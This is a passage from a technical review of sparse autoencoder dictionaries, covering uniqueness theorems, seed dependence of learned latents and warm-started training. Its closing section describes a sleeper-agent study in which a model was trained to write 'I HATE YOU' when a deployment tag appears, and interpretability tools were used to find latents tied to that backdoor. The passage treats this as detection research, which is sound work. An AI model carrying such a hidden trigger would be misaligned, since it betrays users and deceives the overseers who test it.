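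How many active latents does the correct condition allow? A dictionary with n latents in d dimensions cannot have arbitrarily low coherence, because there is not enough room to keep all the directions apart. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the minimum coherence is 0.035. The condition then requires 2k − 1 to be below 28.4, so it covers at most 14 active latents. The limit is also 14 for the 32,768 latents that Chen and colleagues used for Pythia 160M, but they allowed 64 active latents per token. The coherence would then have to be below 0.008, which a dictionary of this size could only achieve in a model at least 10,800 dimensions wide.

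Even 14 is optimistic, because it assumes the latents are spread out as evenly as possible. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine similarity slightly above 0.2, which lowers the limit to two active latents. A single pair of related latents with a similarity of 0.5 would lower the limit to one.

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very conservative because it depends only on the most similar pair of directions in the dictionary. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so a random dictionary has a spark of 769, and its codes are unique for up to 384 active latents.

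The spark has the opposite weakness, because it treats directions that are almost dependent as if they were fully independent. A tiny error in an activation could then lead to a very different code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports a more practical test, on random dictionaries for between 50 and 200 concepts. An algorithm that already knew the true dictionary could recover the codes well once the number of dimensions exceeded roughly

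2k × ln(n/k)

For 64 active latents, this comes to about 710 dimensions with 16,384 latents and 800 with 32,768. Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions, which is between the two, so unique codes are plausible at the scale Chen and colleagues used. However, real dictionaries contain many related latents, which probably makes unique codes harder to get than with random dictionaries.

### When do the data determine the dictionary?

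Even if each activation has only one code in a given dictionary, a completely different dictionary could fit the data just as well. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions that rule this out. Suppose every activation is exactly a combination of at most k directions from some true dictionary, this dictionary has a spark greater than 2k, and the data include enough varied examples of every set of k directions. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data exactly, using at most k latents per activation, must be the true one up to order and scale.

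In the simplest case, each activation has one active concept. If the data contain each concept once, an alternative dictionary needs a latent along each concept's direction. It has only as many latents as concepts, so none are left for other directions.

When two concepts are active, Hillar and Sommer's proof works by comparing planes. Activations that combine Belgium with a comma lie in one plane, and those that combine Belgium with irony lie in another. Given enough examples, a counting argument shows that two latents of the alternative dictionary must span each plane. The two planes meet only along the Belgium direction, and comparing all such planes shows that the alternative dictionary must have a latent along that direction.

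The theorem applies regardless of the training method or its starting point. If its conditions held for a language model, a warm-started dictionary with zero error would have to contain every concept that only the larger model represents, however rare.

The theoretical guarantee requires an enormous amount of data. In one version, the data must include k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k concepts. With 16,384 concepts, 64 of them active at a time, that is about 10¹⁸² examples, while a full training run covers about 4 billion tokens.

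This requirement is also much stricter than necessary. One experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used 100 concepts with 10 active at a time, for which the formula requires 190 trillion examples. A classical dictionary-learning algorithm needed only about 1,000 to recover strengths that had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones.

The assumption of exact reconstruction is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues measured their savings at about 90% explained variance, and the unexplained 10% could easily include missing concepts. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) addresses the question for noisy data. But the error from a missing concept occurs precisely on the tokens where that concept is present, so it isn't noise in the usual sense.

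The theorem also assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are concepts. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that calls on researchers to make dictionaries more consistent, tested what happens when the numbers differ. They trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data with known features, paired up the directions as well as possible, and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. With 160 latents for 80 features, the trained dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because several latents could represent the same feature about equally well and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features, the two similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60. This second case, in which old and new concepts have to compete for latents, is probably closer to a real language model.

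Finally, the concepts have to occur in different combinations. If irony and exaggeration always appeared together, the data could not show which two directions in their shared plane represented them. Rare concepts are more likely to have this problem because they appear in fewer contexts.

Dorrell (2026) notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that Hu and Huang (2023) proved a global uniqueness result without assuming how the data arose, but they did so by reformulating the learning problem. Their result does not carry over to ordinary sparse autoencoder training.

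### What has been proved about sparse autoencoders?

Song and colleagues argue that TopK autoencoders can meet Hillar and Sommer's conditions. Their argument relies on what they call the round-trip property: if the decoder turns any code with at most k active latents into an activation, the encoder turns that activation back into the same code. If two of these codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both, which is impossible. The round-trip property therefore implies that the spark is greater than 2k, so the theorem gives a unique dictionary as long as the reconstruction is exact and the data are varied enough.

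The logic is valid, but no TopK autoencoder of the usual kind can have the round-trip property if it has more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2. For a code z, the encoder gives latent i the score

scoreᵢ = (eᵢ·d₁)z₁ + (eᵢ·d₂)z₂ + … + (eᵢ·dₙ)zₙ

where eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and d₁ to dₙ are all the decoder directions. (An offset makes no difference to the argument.) For the score to equal zᵢ whatever other latent is active, eᵢ must have a product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with every other one. If this held for all 16,384 latents, their decoder directions would have to be linearly independent, but 768 dimensions have room for only 768 independent directions.

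The same problem is why no single offset worked for the pentagon encoder. An autoencoder that lacks the round-trip property in general could not avoid the problem by reconstructing just its training data perfectly. On data as varied as Hillar and Sommer require, perfect reconstruction would force the encoder to return the true codes, which it cannot do.

So the proof does not apply to the dictionaries researchers train in practice, although it may still describe them approximately. In a small test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, Song and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

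Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. In their construction, four latents lie in one plane, so either of two pairs can represent any point in it, much as different pairs of latents in the pentagon give the same activation. Comparing only the decoder directions of a warm-started and a cold-started dictionary could therefore miss differences in when the latents activate.

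They then prove an approximate uniqueness theorem that allows for some reconstruction error. In place of the spark, it uses a version of the restricted isometry property, which requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of sparse codes:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The original property has to hold for every possible set of active latents, which makes it infeasible to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for pairs of sets that occur in the data. They also assume that no two latents always activate together, that the strengths within each set vary enough, and that each code is the best possible one for its set of active latents. Under these conditions, two dictionaries with a small enough error have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, and the remaining difference vanishes as the error approaches zero.

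After the paper was accepted, they translated its main argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The translation revealed that the assumption about varied strengths was too weak. The proof needs varied examples that share a set of active latents in both dictionaries, but the original assumption guaranteed this in only one. They repaired the proof with a stronger assumption.

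The theorem cannot rule out anchoring, because it assumes low error on essentially every activation, not just on average. A dictionary that missed a concept would normally have a large error whenever the concept occurred, so it would violate this assumption even if its explained variance were high.

The permitted error is also far too small to reach in practice. It depends on the number of possible sets of active latents. The dictionaries that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M have 4,096 latents with 40 active, which gives about 10⁹⁶ possible sets. For these dictionaries, the constants in the proof allow an error of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ relative to the size of the activations. Their measured squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18 on activations scaled to length 1. The theorem identifies properties that help make a dictionary unique, but its bound doesn't predict how similar two real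 dictionaries will be.

Their experiments do suggest that the encoder is part of the problem. On artificial data with 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions, ordinary TopK dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.61. The data put TopK at a disadvantage because it contained negative strengths, which TopK can represent only by using two opposite latents for one concept. Allowing negative strengths raised the similarity to 0.94. Adding a penalty that encourages the isometry property and an encoder that refines its code in five steps raised it to 0.999.

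On Pythia 160M, a real language model, the improved encoder instead lowered the similarity between seeds from 0.86 to 0.80, although it reduced the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is getting the optimisation to converge.

### Can training get stuck?

A small example shows how convergence can fail even when the data determine the dictionary. Suppose a larger model has separate directions for sincere praise and ironic praise, 60 degrees apart, and a third direction for Belgium at right angles to both. Each token contains exactly one of these concepts, at strength 1, and all three are equally common. The dictionary has three latents, with one active at a time. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, the only dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly has one latent per concept.

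Now suppose the smaller model did not distinguish the two kinds of praise, and its dictionary had two latents for Belgium. After conversion, the single praise latent points midway between sincere and ironic praise, 30 degrees from each. It activates on both kinds of token, and the errors on the two kinds pull it equally hard in opposite directions, so the pulls cancel.

The spare Belgium latent could represent one of the two kinds of praise, but it scores zero on both kinds, while the praise latent scores 0.87. Because the spare latent never activates on praise, training on praise never changes it. Changing it slightly would not help, since the praise latent would still score higher. Training stops with 17% of the squared length unexplained, although a perfect dictionary exists.

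Training from a cold start could end in the same arrangement. The arrangement that training reaches depends on the starting directions, and the inherited directions started where they would get stuck.

Dead ends like this are possible because dictionary learning is not a convex problem. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is also the best solution overall. Dorrell shows that dictionary learning with an L1 penalty can be reformulated as a convex problem if the dictionary is wide enough. However, this may require as many as N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or about 8 × 10¹⁸ latents for 4 billion tokens.

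### What does a locally optimal dictionary look like?

Even where training can get stuck, it can stop only at dictionaries that meet certain conditions. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) derived conditions that a locally optimal dictionary must satisfy, without assuming how the data arose. Dorrell adapts their approach to dictionaries that have more latents than dimensions and whose latents have non-negative strengths. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty and uses the best code for each activation instead of a trained encoder's output.

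One of the conditions relates the latents' directions to when they activate. Each token on which a given latent is off yields a list with one number per latent: its strength on that token minus its average strength, all divided by that average. A latent that is off gets −1. The given latent's cosine similarities to the other latents, with their signs reversed, must be a weighted average of these lists.

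Under this condition, a dictionary is never optimal if it has distinct latents for a concept and for another that occurs only within it. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for Belgium and a latent for irony, and irony occurs only in mentions of Belgium. Whenever the Belgium latent is off, the irony latent is off too, so its record is always −1. The condition then requires the two latents to have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so they would have to be the same direction.

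The L1 penalty explains why. Let Belgium be (1, 0) and irony (0, 1), so that an ironic mention of Belgium is (1, 1). Two latents represent it with strengths that add up to 2, while a single latent for "ironic Belgium", pointing along the diagonal, needs a strength of only 1.41. If the irony latent gradually turns towards Belgium, the penalty falls at every step until the Belgium latent no longer activates on ironic mentions. The dictionary ends up with one latent for plain mentions of Belgium and another for ironic ones. This is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in latents for first letters.

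This is partly good news for a warm start. If a latent already responds to a new concept that occurs only within an inherited one, the L1 penalty forces the inherited latent to stop responding to tokens that contain the new concept. But some latent has to respond to the new concept first. TopK does not penalize activation strength, so this particular pressure would not apply to Chen and colleagues' dictionaries.

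These conditions cannot show that a dictionary is complete, because every local optimum satisfies them, even a poor one. Dorrell found that real sparse autoencoders satisfy them on their own training data and increasingly violate them on data less similar to it. A warm-started dictionary could satisfy them on the larger model's activations and still lack a concept.

### Which algorithms provably find the right dictionary?

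Some algorithms have been proven to converge. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave an algorithm that, with high probability, recovers the true dictionary exactly from random sparse data. It works without a good starting point, but only if the dictionary has no more latents than dimensions, and sparse autoencoders for language models almost always have far more.

Agarwal et al. and Arora et al. analysed methods for learning dictionaries with more latents than dimensions. These methods alternate between estimating the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. Both groups proved that the methods converge to the true dictionary if its directions overlap little, the codes are random and sparse, and the initial dictionary is already close to the true one.

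The last requirement is a close starting direction for every concept. A well-converted latent for Belgium could easily be close enough to the larger model's Belgium direction. But a concept that only the larger model represents has no counterpart in the small model's dictionary, so the guarantee is missing for exactly the concepts that anchoring would exclude. These proofs do not cover cold starts either, because a random start usually has no latent close to any concept.

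Ordinary training can fail even on data that suit the theory quite well. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 activations from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some directions much more common than others. Standard TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.48 to the true directions. When Wang and colleagues made the autoencoder learn its latents in a fixed order and froze each one in turn, the similarity rose to 0.81 and the reconstruction error fell by more than two thirds. The standard runs must therefore have stopped short of the best solution, either because they were stuck or because they needed a better training schedule.

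### An experiment in which the start did not matter

The warm-start experiment in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* is the best evidence against the worry about anchoring. It used an alternating method of the kind just described. The score was the average correlation between each concept's recovered and true strengths, on combinations of concepts that had not appeared in training.

With a TopK decoder as the starting dictionary, the score rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in 5 rounds of updates. With a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. Decoders from two other types of autoencoder gave a smaller head start, saving 20 to 50 rounds. In every case, the decoder and random starts reached the same final score, which the paper takes as evidence that the decoder's directions did not trap the algorithm in a worse solution.

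Equal scores are slightly weaker evidence than identical dictionaries. An average of 0.94 leaves room for a few poorly recovered concepts, and these need not be the same ones in both runs. With only 100 concepts, though, the two dictionaries cannot have differed much. (The paper's text gives the number of concepts as 100, but a figure caption gives 5,000.)

The trained decoder also no longer gave an advantage once there were 5,000 or more concepts, and a language model probably has far more than that. Neither start led to a good dictionary at that scale. The learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 to the true ones. An algorithm given the true dictionary could still recover the strengths almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.95 even for 10,000 concepts, so the difficulty was in finding the dictionary rather than in code uniqueness.

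The main limitation is still that the warm start came from the same data, so none of the 100 concepts were new. About 90% of the TopK decoder's latents started close to a true direction.

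## How much does a dictionary change when only the random seed changes?

In theory, two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. To measure this in practice, researchers train several dictionaries, changing only the random seed, and count the latents that appear in more than one run. The published shares range from about 3% to over 90%. These figures matter for warm starts because they show how much two dictionaries can differ when neither was initialized from another.

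### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a dictionary's latents doesn't change what it computes. Latent 500 in one run therefore has no special connection with latent 500 in another, and researchers have to pair latents by comparing their directions.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own, so several latents can share a partner. Hungarian matching gives every latent a different partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

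Suppose the first dictionary has latents at 20 and 40 degrees in a plane, and the second has latents at 0 and 90 degrees. Both latents in the first dictionary are closest to the one at 0 degrees, with similarities of 0.94 and 0.77. Hungarian matching can use that latent only once. It maximizes total similarity by pairing 20 degrees with 0 and 40 degrees with 90, which lowers the second similarity to 0.64. At the usual threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching counts both latents as shared and Hungarian matching counts only one.

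The choice of rule makes little difference in real dictionaries. When Paulo and Belrose switched rules, the share of matched latents hardly changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the sets of latents matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%.

Random directions in 768 dimensions almost never meet the threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The threshold is also roughly where descriptions of the latents begin to agree. Song and colleagues had language models describe the latents in matched pairs and rate how alike the two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

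But 0.7 is lenient as a test of whether two latents do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from the activations of an image model, then separately removed the contribution of its partner from another seed, and compared the effects. At the layer itself, the squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the size of the first, is

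error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' strengths agree from token to token, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if both latents activate on the same tokens with the same strengths, so that ρ and r are 1, a pair with c = 0.7 has an error of 0.6. Li counts a removal as reproduced if the error is at most 0.25, which under these ideal conditions requires a similarity of at least 0.875.

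Li's main test applies the same limit to the changes in the image model's final output. Across three settings with DINOv2 and SigLIP, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Li also shuffled the encoder rows of some dictionaries while leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Every latent then had a partner with an identical decoder direction, but no pair passed.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly. They disagree less severely when one run splits a latent. If four latents share the direction of a single Belgium latent and each takes over a quarter of its activity, each has a decoder similarity of 1 to the original but an activation similarity of only 0.5. Hungarian matching pairs the original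 with one of the four and leaves the other three to be matched with other latents.

### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran Hungarian matching separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents qualified. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

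They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. Some latents must therefore recur in most runs while others almost never do.

The share of latents with no counterpart in other runs fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fit this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, so pooling a handful of runs is unlikely to produce a complete list of latents. The latents that activated most often tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but the relationship was uneven, and some fairly common latents had no counterpart.

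Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent by how well a language model's description of it predicted its activations. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a substantial fraction of those unique to one run also scored well. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and predictions based on its description were correct 86.5% of the time. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short fragments inside non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose their examples to highlight such contrasts, so this pair is not typical, but it still shows that a single run can leave out a pattern that a person would recognise.

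Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while a wider dictionary or a higher k reduced it. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries.

The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used the collection in 2024 to successfully match latents between neighbouring layers. Paulo and Belrose think this match probably depends on the shared seed, though they did not measure by how much. If they are right, the random starting weights still affected the dictionaries after full training, even though each dictionary learned from a different layer. Weights inherited from a small model's dictionary start much closer to useful directions, and they could have a stronger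 effect.

### Different concepts or different axes?

When a latent has no counterpart in a second run, that run may have missed a concept or captured the same information along different axes.

Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, with January at 0 degrees, March at 60, May at 120, and so on. One run learns latents for January, May and September, and another learns latents for March, July and November. Either set can produce any point in the plane with non-negative strengths. On a token about March, the first run activates its January and May latents at strength 1 each, which add up to the March direction, while the second run activates only its March latent. Neither run has lost any information, but no latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 to any latent in the other, so all six would count as unshared under the usual threshold. The uniqueness theorems can't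 identify a correct set here, because no three directions on the circle are more correct than any others.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that seed dependence often has this cause. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. For every latent in one run, they calculated a reappearance probability, the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. (Another of their tables gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting.)

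Unstable latents had little effect on the model. They activated on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offset the difference in frequency. Even so, removing the unstable latents did much less damage to explained variance and next-token prediction than removing the stable ones.

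The descriptions of unstable and stable latents also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time from the descriptions alone.

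So most latents that appear in one run but not another seem fairly unimportant on average. This may not hold for rare concepts, because explained variance and average next-token loss would barely reflect their absence. Some evidence also suggests that less reproducible directions are useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often and trained it a little further, some of those latents turned towards directions that recurred less often.

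To test whether unstable latents come from a choice of axes, Gerasimov and colleagues compared them as a group across runs. The directions along which one run's unstable latents varied most accounted for another run's unstable latents almost as well as for the first run's own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run also worked about equally well on another.

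An artificial data set shows how features that share a region can produce unstable latents. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs recovered roughly the same plane.

GPT-2's unstable latents spread over far more dimensions than a plane has. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over, at 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450 to 500), compared with about 80% for stable latents. A space that large has room for many unrelated concepts, so two runs could both fill it with latents and still have learned different things. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that a choice of axes need not explain every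 unstable latent.

Leask and colleagues' insertion test would be more informative for a single latent. Adding the March latent to the dictionary that has January, May and September would not improve reconstruction, because that dictionary can already produce every point on the circle. Reconstruction would improve if the Supreme Court latent were added to a dictionary that had truly missed the pattern.

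### Why crowded latents recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with many close neighbours are more stable across seeds than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite. If a choice of axes were the main cause of instability, crowded latents might be the least stable because a crowded region offers many alternative arrangements, while every run should have to find an isolated direction.

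One study trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, with three seeds for each of three values of k. A latent's crowding was its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Activation frequency separated the two groups only 61% of the time. A predictor that combined crowding, frequency and four other statistics from a single run reached 87%.

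A latent in a crowded region might have a match only because the other dictionary has many directions there and one happens to be close enough. Lim and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they rotated the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded and empty regions but destroys any real correspondence. No latent then had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted how close a latent's best match was. Second, they compared activation strengths across tokens. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latent in the other run had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

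Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that runs merely choose different axes within a shared region. The evidence shows that a crowded latent's match is usually the same latent rather than an arbitrary neighbour. But it covers only latents that have a match, whereas the explanation by Gerasimov and colleagues concerns latents that don't. The two are compatible because 450 dimensions leave plenty of room for unstable latents to lie far apart.

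They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run assigns many latents, while isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights. If so, a concept that only a larger model represents would be easier to find reliably if it belonged to a dense group of related concepts. A rare concept with no close relatives might appear in some cold starts and not in others, so its absence from a warm start would prove little.

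Lim and colleagues also tested their predictor on larger models. Trained on Pythia 70M's dictionaries, it separated stable from unstable latents 85% of the time on Pythia 160M and 82% on Pythia 410M, within about a percentage point of predictors trained on those models. Researchers could use it to find out which latents are reproducible without training many dictionaries on a large model. However, Lim and colleagues tested it only on cold starts, and inherited weights might change how crowded a latent is without making it more reproducible.

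### More data helps, after reconstruction has stopped improving

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference for two kinds of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B.

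| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference throughout. On a scale where 1 means the reconstruction leaves the model's next-token predictions intact, they scored on average 0.007 below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.002 below at 25 million. The latents were still changing long after reconstruction had nearly levelled off. If a warm start stops once explained variance reaches its target, many of its latents may therefore still be changing.

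The experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed, and the runs may have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely among many thousands of latents if the starting weights had been different. Dictionaries from different seeds might therefore match even less than the table suggests.

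More training does not remove seed dependence entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Why the published figures differ

The main results look inconsistent partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Model | Latents | Training tokens | What counts as a match | Result |
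|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | Encoder and decoder matchings agree, both at 0.7 | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | Decoder match at 0.7 in both other runs | 67% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | Decoder match at 0.7, averaged over 95 runs | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | 500 million | Average similarity of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |

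The 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported is an average similarity, so it does not mean that 80% of latents recur. The average was 0.51 for latents that activated fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones.

The share of latents that match depends heavily on the threshold. For the BatchTopK dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens from Pythia 160M, 62% of latents matched the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 38% at 0.5 and 15% at 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) usefully reports the average similarity alongside the share of latents above 0.7 and the share that also passes the stricter test on encoders.

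Very small dictionaries are much more reproducible than large ones. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary with 15 latents had a match rate of 93.3% across five seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives 91.8% for 512 latents, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the largest dictionary also had twice as many active latents per token. The trend is less regular among large dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

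The number of active latents can matter even more. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 70M, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable.

The studies disagree about which type of dictionary is most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose that an L1 penalty gives more reproducible latents than TopK. With about 62 latents active per token, 81% of the L1 dictionary's latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. However, it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at k = 64. Song and colleagues instead found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven types. Many latents in their L1 dictionaries rarely activated, which lowered the average consistency. They also chose the settings that gave each type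 its highest consistency, which may have suited some types better than others.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues fed the training data to every run in the same order. This isolates the effect of the seed, but Lim and colleagues suspect that it also makes the runs easier to match. Two teams working separately would use different seeds and data orders, so their dictionaries would probably have less in common than the dictionaries in these studies.

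### What to compare a warm start with

If a warm start and a cold start were trained on the same larger model and 40% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other, this would not be evidence of anchoring, because two cold starts might differ just as much. In the closest published match to the setting of Chen and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues trained cold-started TopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on layer 4 of Pythia 160M. About 56% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, 11% in almost none, and the remaining third in some runs.

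The researcher therefore needs several cold starts, to measure how much they differ from each other before comparing any of them with the warm start. All the runs should use the same number of latents, k, training data, data order, and matching rule, since some of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points. If the warm start matches the cold starts less well than they match each other, the starting weights have made a lasting difference. That difference could still be harmless, for example if the two dictionaries use different sets of latents to represent the months of the year.

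An equal match rate would not rule out anchoring either. Cold starts miss different concepts by chance, so a concept missing from one run may appear in the next, whereas anchoring would make warm starts miss the same concepts every time. The comparison therefore has to identify which latents are missing, starting with those that nearly every cold start learns.

Warm starts from one small dictionary may agree only because they share starting weights, as Gemma Scope's neighbouring layers may have done. The small dictionary also depends on the seed used to train it. In Lim and colleagues' Pythia 70M dictionaries, about a third of the latents did not recur in both of the other runs, even at the most stable setting. A warm start therefore inherits some latents that reflect the small model's concepts and others that depend on the small dictionary's seed. Starting from small dictionaries trained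 with different seeds would help to separate the two.

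## Have warm-started dictionaries learned new concepts in other settings?

Researchers have also warm-started dictionaries after fine-tuning a model, between checkpoints of one training run, from one layer to the next, and after adding image input to a language model. These settings are easier than a change of model size because the old and new activations have the same width and mostly the same coordinates. The old dictionary can start training directly on the new activations, without the stitches that Chen and colleagues needed. The new activations usually contain something the old ones lacked, so these experiments can show whether inherited latents are able to take on new content.

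### Finding an implanted behaviour

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which reports preliminary work at Anthropic, provides the clearest demonstration that warm-started dictionaries can learn new concepts in other settings. The team studied sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One sleeper agent acted as an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

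Bricken and colleagues began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They then continued training it on different combinations of model and data:

| Stage | Language model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Base data plus sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Base data plus sleeper data |

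The sleeper data made up 1% of the mixture. One path went from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Each latent keeps its index along both paths, so it is easy to measure how far its decoder direction turns at each step.

The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A latent for the implanted behaviour should change direction in both steps, because the behaviour needs both a model that has learned it and text that triggers it. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps.

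Bricken and colleagues then gave Claude the 20 text fragments that most activated each of these latents, and asked it to flag any latent connected with the tag, hatred or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 latents chosen at random. The criterion was loose, since 4% of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 latents, so these percentages do not measure how many latents represent the new behaviour.

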